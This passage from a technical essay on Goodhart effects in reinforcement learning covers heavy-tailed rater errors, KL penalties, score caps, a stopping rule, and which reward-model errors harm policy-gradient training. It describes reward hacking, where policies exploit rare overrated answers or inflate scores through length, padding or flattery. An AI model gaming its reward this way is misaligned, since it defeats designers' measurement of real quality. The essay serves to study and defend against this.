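If errors follow a normal distribution, they become rare very quickly as they get larger. Fewer than one percent of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. A very high score is therefore extremely unlikely to come from error alone, and usually comes from a combination of quality and error. Raising the threshold keeps raising the average quality, as in the earlier example where half of the apparent gain was real.

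A *heavy-tailed* distribution produces extreme values much more often than a light-tailed one. If the chance of an error larger than $x$ falls as $1/x^2$, an error above 20 is still a quarter as likely as one above 10. A very high score then most likely comes from a single huge error on an answer of ordinary quality.

The next table compares two invented raters. True quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first rater's errors are normally distributed, also with a standard deviation of 1. The second rater scores 99% of answers exactly right and overrates the rest by at least one point. For $x \geq 1$, its chance of overrating an answer by more than $x$ points is $0.01/x^2$.

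| Lowest score accepted | Average true quality, normal errors | Average true quality, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |

The second rater is nearly always right, so it is better under mild selection and would probably score higher on an ordinary accuracy test. Under strong selection it is almost useless, because hardly any answers deserve a 6 but a few receive one by mistake.

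The essay outlines the general conditions. Selecting harder eventually returns average quality to its level without selection if the errors have tails heavier than an exponential distribution's and sufficiently heavier than those of true quality. Harder selection keeps improving quality for as long as better answers exist if the errors have tails lighter than an exponential's, as normal and bounded errors do. Heavy-tailed errors are also harmless if true quality has much heavier tails, because the highest scores then mostly belong to outstanding answers.

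Independence is a strong assumption here, as noted in the essay. If errors are independent, selection never does worse on average than picking at random, but it can do worse when answers that fool the rater also tend to be bad. For example, Fu and colleagues got nonsense when they trained on raw scores.

A reader of the essay suggested averaging many independent raters to smooth out large errors, but doubted that truly independent raters exist. Even if they do, averaging helps less than one might expect. Suppose five independent raters all make the second rater's kind of error. One of them overrates an answer by more than 6 points about once in 3,600 answers. Their mean is too high by that much about once in 18,000, because a single rater's error above 30 points is enough to raise it that far. Their median is too high by that much only about once in five billion, because three raters must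 make large errors on the same answer. A trick that fools three of the five at once would remove the median's advantage.

### What a KL penalty and a cap do to the tail

A later post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (2024), covers how a KL penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Rare answers with enormous scores can raise the expected reward a lot while adding little divergence. Suppose the policy moves one percent of its probability onto answers that the second rater from earlier overrates by more than 1,000 points, and that these answers had a starting probability of one in 100 million. The expected reward rises by at least 10 points, and the divergence is only about 0.13. If the policy instead chooses answers overrated by more than a million points, the reward rises by at least 10,000, for a divergence of 0.27. The average true quality doesn't change in either case.

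With normal errors, the penalty eventually outweighs the gain from the same move, because the divergence grows with the square of the error while the reward grows only in proportion to it. The penalty can therefore limit how far a policy exploits normal errors, but no fixed $\tau$ is large enough to do this for heavy-tailed errors.

In practice, training would be unlikely to sample an answer with an initial probability of one in 100 million. It could still reach such an answer gradually if slightly overrated answers resemble badly overrated ones, as they do when a rater gives longer answers higher scores.

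With a cap, an answer overrated by a million points earns no more than one that just reaches the cap. In the table, if the cap is 3, even the strongest selection can only pick at random among answers scoring at least 3. Their average quality is 1.9, and selecting harder can't lower it. A cap at 10 would let the average fall to 0.2. For this rater, the best cap is between 2 and 3.

With normal errors, a cap at 3 would limit average quality to 1.8, while harder selection without the cap could raise it to 5.1. Whether to cap a score therefore depends on the rater's largest errors, which the designer knows least about. If exploits are worse than ordinary answers, as they often are, the cap also has to be low enough for honest answers to reach it, because otherwise the top-scoring answers may all be exploits.

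The shape of a reward also affects whether an agent gains from taking risks. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) studies an agent that can make its output more variable, at no cost, without changing the average. The employer discourages this by ensuring that the agent's benefit never rises at an increasing rate. A reward that rises in a straight line and then stays flat at a cap meets this condition. For example, an agent at a cap of 3 earns 3 if it takes no risk, but an average of 2 if it gambles on an equal chance of a margin of 1 or 5. A logistic reward meets the condition only for an agent that is ahead, so an agent that is behind still gains from taking risks, as in Go.

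### Stopping before the true reward falls

A designer can stop optimising the signal early instead of weakening it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping rule from the picture described in the first section, where policies are points and each reward is a slope with the same tilt everywhere. The possible policies fill a region with flat walls. Training climbs the proxy's slope, and until it reaches a wall, the true reward rises too if the uphill directions of the two slopes are less than 90 degrees apart. At a wall, training has to slide along it in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

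In a small invented case, the proxy is twice an answer's accuracy plus its length, and the true reward is accuracy minus half the length. Accuracy can't exceed 1, and length can't exceed 2. Training starts with both at zero and takes the steepest path up the proxy.

| Point on the path | Accuracy | Length | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy reaches its maximum | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
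| End | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Once accuracy has reached its limit, the only way to raise the proxy is to write more. The proxy never fell, which would have been a warning, but its rise slowed from 2.24 points per unit of distance before the limit to 1 point per unit afterwards.

Karwowski and colleagues' rule uses that slowdown. The designer chooses $\theta$, the largest angle they think possible between the proxy and the true reward, and stops training when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below $\sin\theta$ times its steepest possible slope. In the example, the true angle is 53 degrees, so the threshold is $0.8 \times 2.24 = 1.79$, and training stops at the wall. A designer who believed the angle was at most 20 degrees would use a threshold of 0.76 and keep training until the whole gain in true reward was lost.

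They tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids in which an agent looks for an exit. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of their experiments. With a correct bound on the angle, the rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle might fall, though most of them would have kept rising. Measuring distance between policies also takes a lot of computation in large environments, so the rule is more a proof that safe stopping is possible under known conditions than a practical method for language models.

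### Errors that do no harm

Both the pay model and the stopping rule treat a mismatch between proxy and goal as a loss. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some errors make no difference to training and others improve it. Their analysis concerns *policy gradient* methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO. In its simplest form, training strengthens an answer at a rate of

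$$\text{probability of the answer} \times (\text{its reward} - \text{average reward})$$

They sort errors by their effect on how quickly the true reward rises.

| Error in the rater's score | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A wrong score that is still below the starting average | Benign, unless the answer is one of the best |
| A wrong score for an answer that the starting model hardly ever gives | Benign for a limited time |
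| A low score for a mediocre answer that is more common than the best one | Can be beneficial |
| A middling score for a bad answer that is more common than the best one | Can be harmful, by slowing progress |
| A higher score for a bad answer than for the best one | Can be harmful, by causing reward hacking |

A rater's error can sometimes speed up training. Suppose the best answer earns 1 and has a starting probability of 0.001, a mediocre answer earns 0.8 and has a probability of 0.1, and everything else earns −1. The average reward is −0.82. Training strengthens the best answer at a rate of 0.0018 and the mediocre one at 0.16, almost 90 times as fast. The policy settles on the mediocre answer, and the average reward rises close to 0.8. The best answer is then only about 0.2 above average, so training strengthens it slowly. If the rater wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, training strengthens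 only the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that this can save an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

A rare exploit may be safe to ignore in a short training run but dangerous in a long one, so the second row of the table is compatible with Dandapanthula and colleagues' finding that a rare exploit can take over. The exponential formula gives the best policy after unlimited training, whereas Shang and colleagues' guarantee that an error is harmless covers a fixed training time. The guarantee covers an error only if its starting probability is below a limit, which shrinks exponentially with that time. In their setting, with answers described by vectors of length 1, each extra unit of time makes the limit about 22,000 times smaller.

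Their theory also gives a reason to be careful with partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting its response with a verb. One reward gave half a point per instruction, and the other gave a point only for following both. When the model found one instruction much easier at the start of training, partial credit could teach it that instruction alone, while the stricter reward could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked. There were exceptions, including cases where the stricter reward failed and partial credit succeeded. Partial credit is therefore riskier when the model sometimes gets full marks but gets half marks far more often.

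The proofs assume a simplified policy with one prompt and exact knowledge of the average update. They also concern the speed of training, so an error that helps early on could still leave a flaw in the reward that later training exploits.

### What a designer could estimate before training

A few hundred answers from the starting model give its average score and a rough idea of how often it earns partial or full marks. That is enough to spot a likely stall, but measuring how often rarer answers occur takes a larger sample.

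To estimate $k$, a designer can add padding or flattery to an answer without improving it, then compare the rise in score with the rise from a real improvement. Scoring the same edited answers with every rater shows which tricks work on more than one. The estimate is only a lower limit on $k$, because training may produce a more effective trick than any the designer tested.

Estimating the angle between proxy and goal requires some trusted judgements. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expensive evaluations, such as expert opinion, or knowledge of how the rater learned. A correlation measured on ordinary answers is a weaker substitute, since training may break it.

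A rater's rare, large errors are the hardest to measure. The second rater in the earlier table overrates only one answer in 3,600 by more than 6 points, so a sample of a few hundred would probably contain no such error. Checking only the highest-scoring answers is more efficient. About one answer in 1,200 scores above 4 with that rater, and those answers have an average quality of only 0.8. A designer who used the rater to score several thousand answers and had experts check the top few might notice the problem.

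Shang and colleagues also tried to predict which reward model would train a policy best. The usual test measures how often a reward model scores the right answer above the wrong one. Their version doesn't penalize a mistake if the wrong answer still scores below the policy's average, because training would seldom reinforce it. They trained four language models against 13 reward models each, using a separate reward model as a stand-in for the truth. The new test usually predicted improvement better than the old one, but its correlation with the actual gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.
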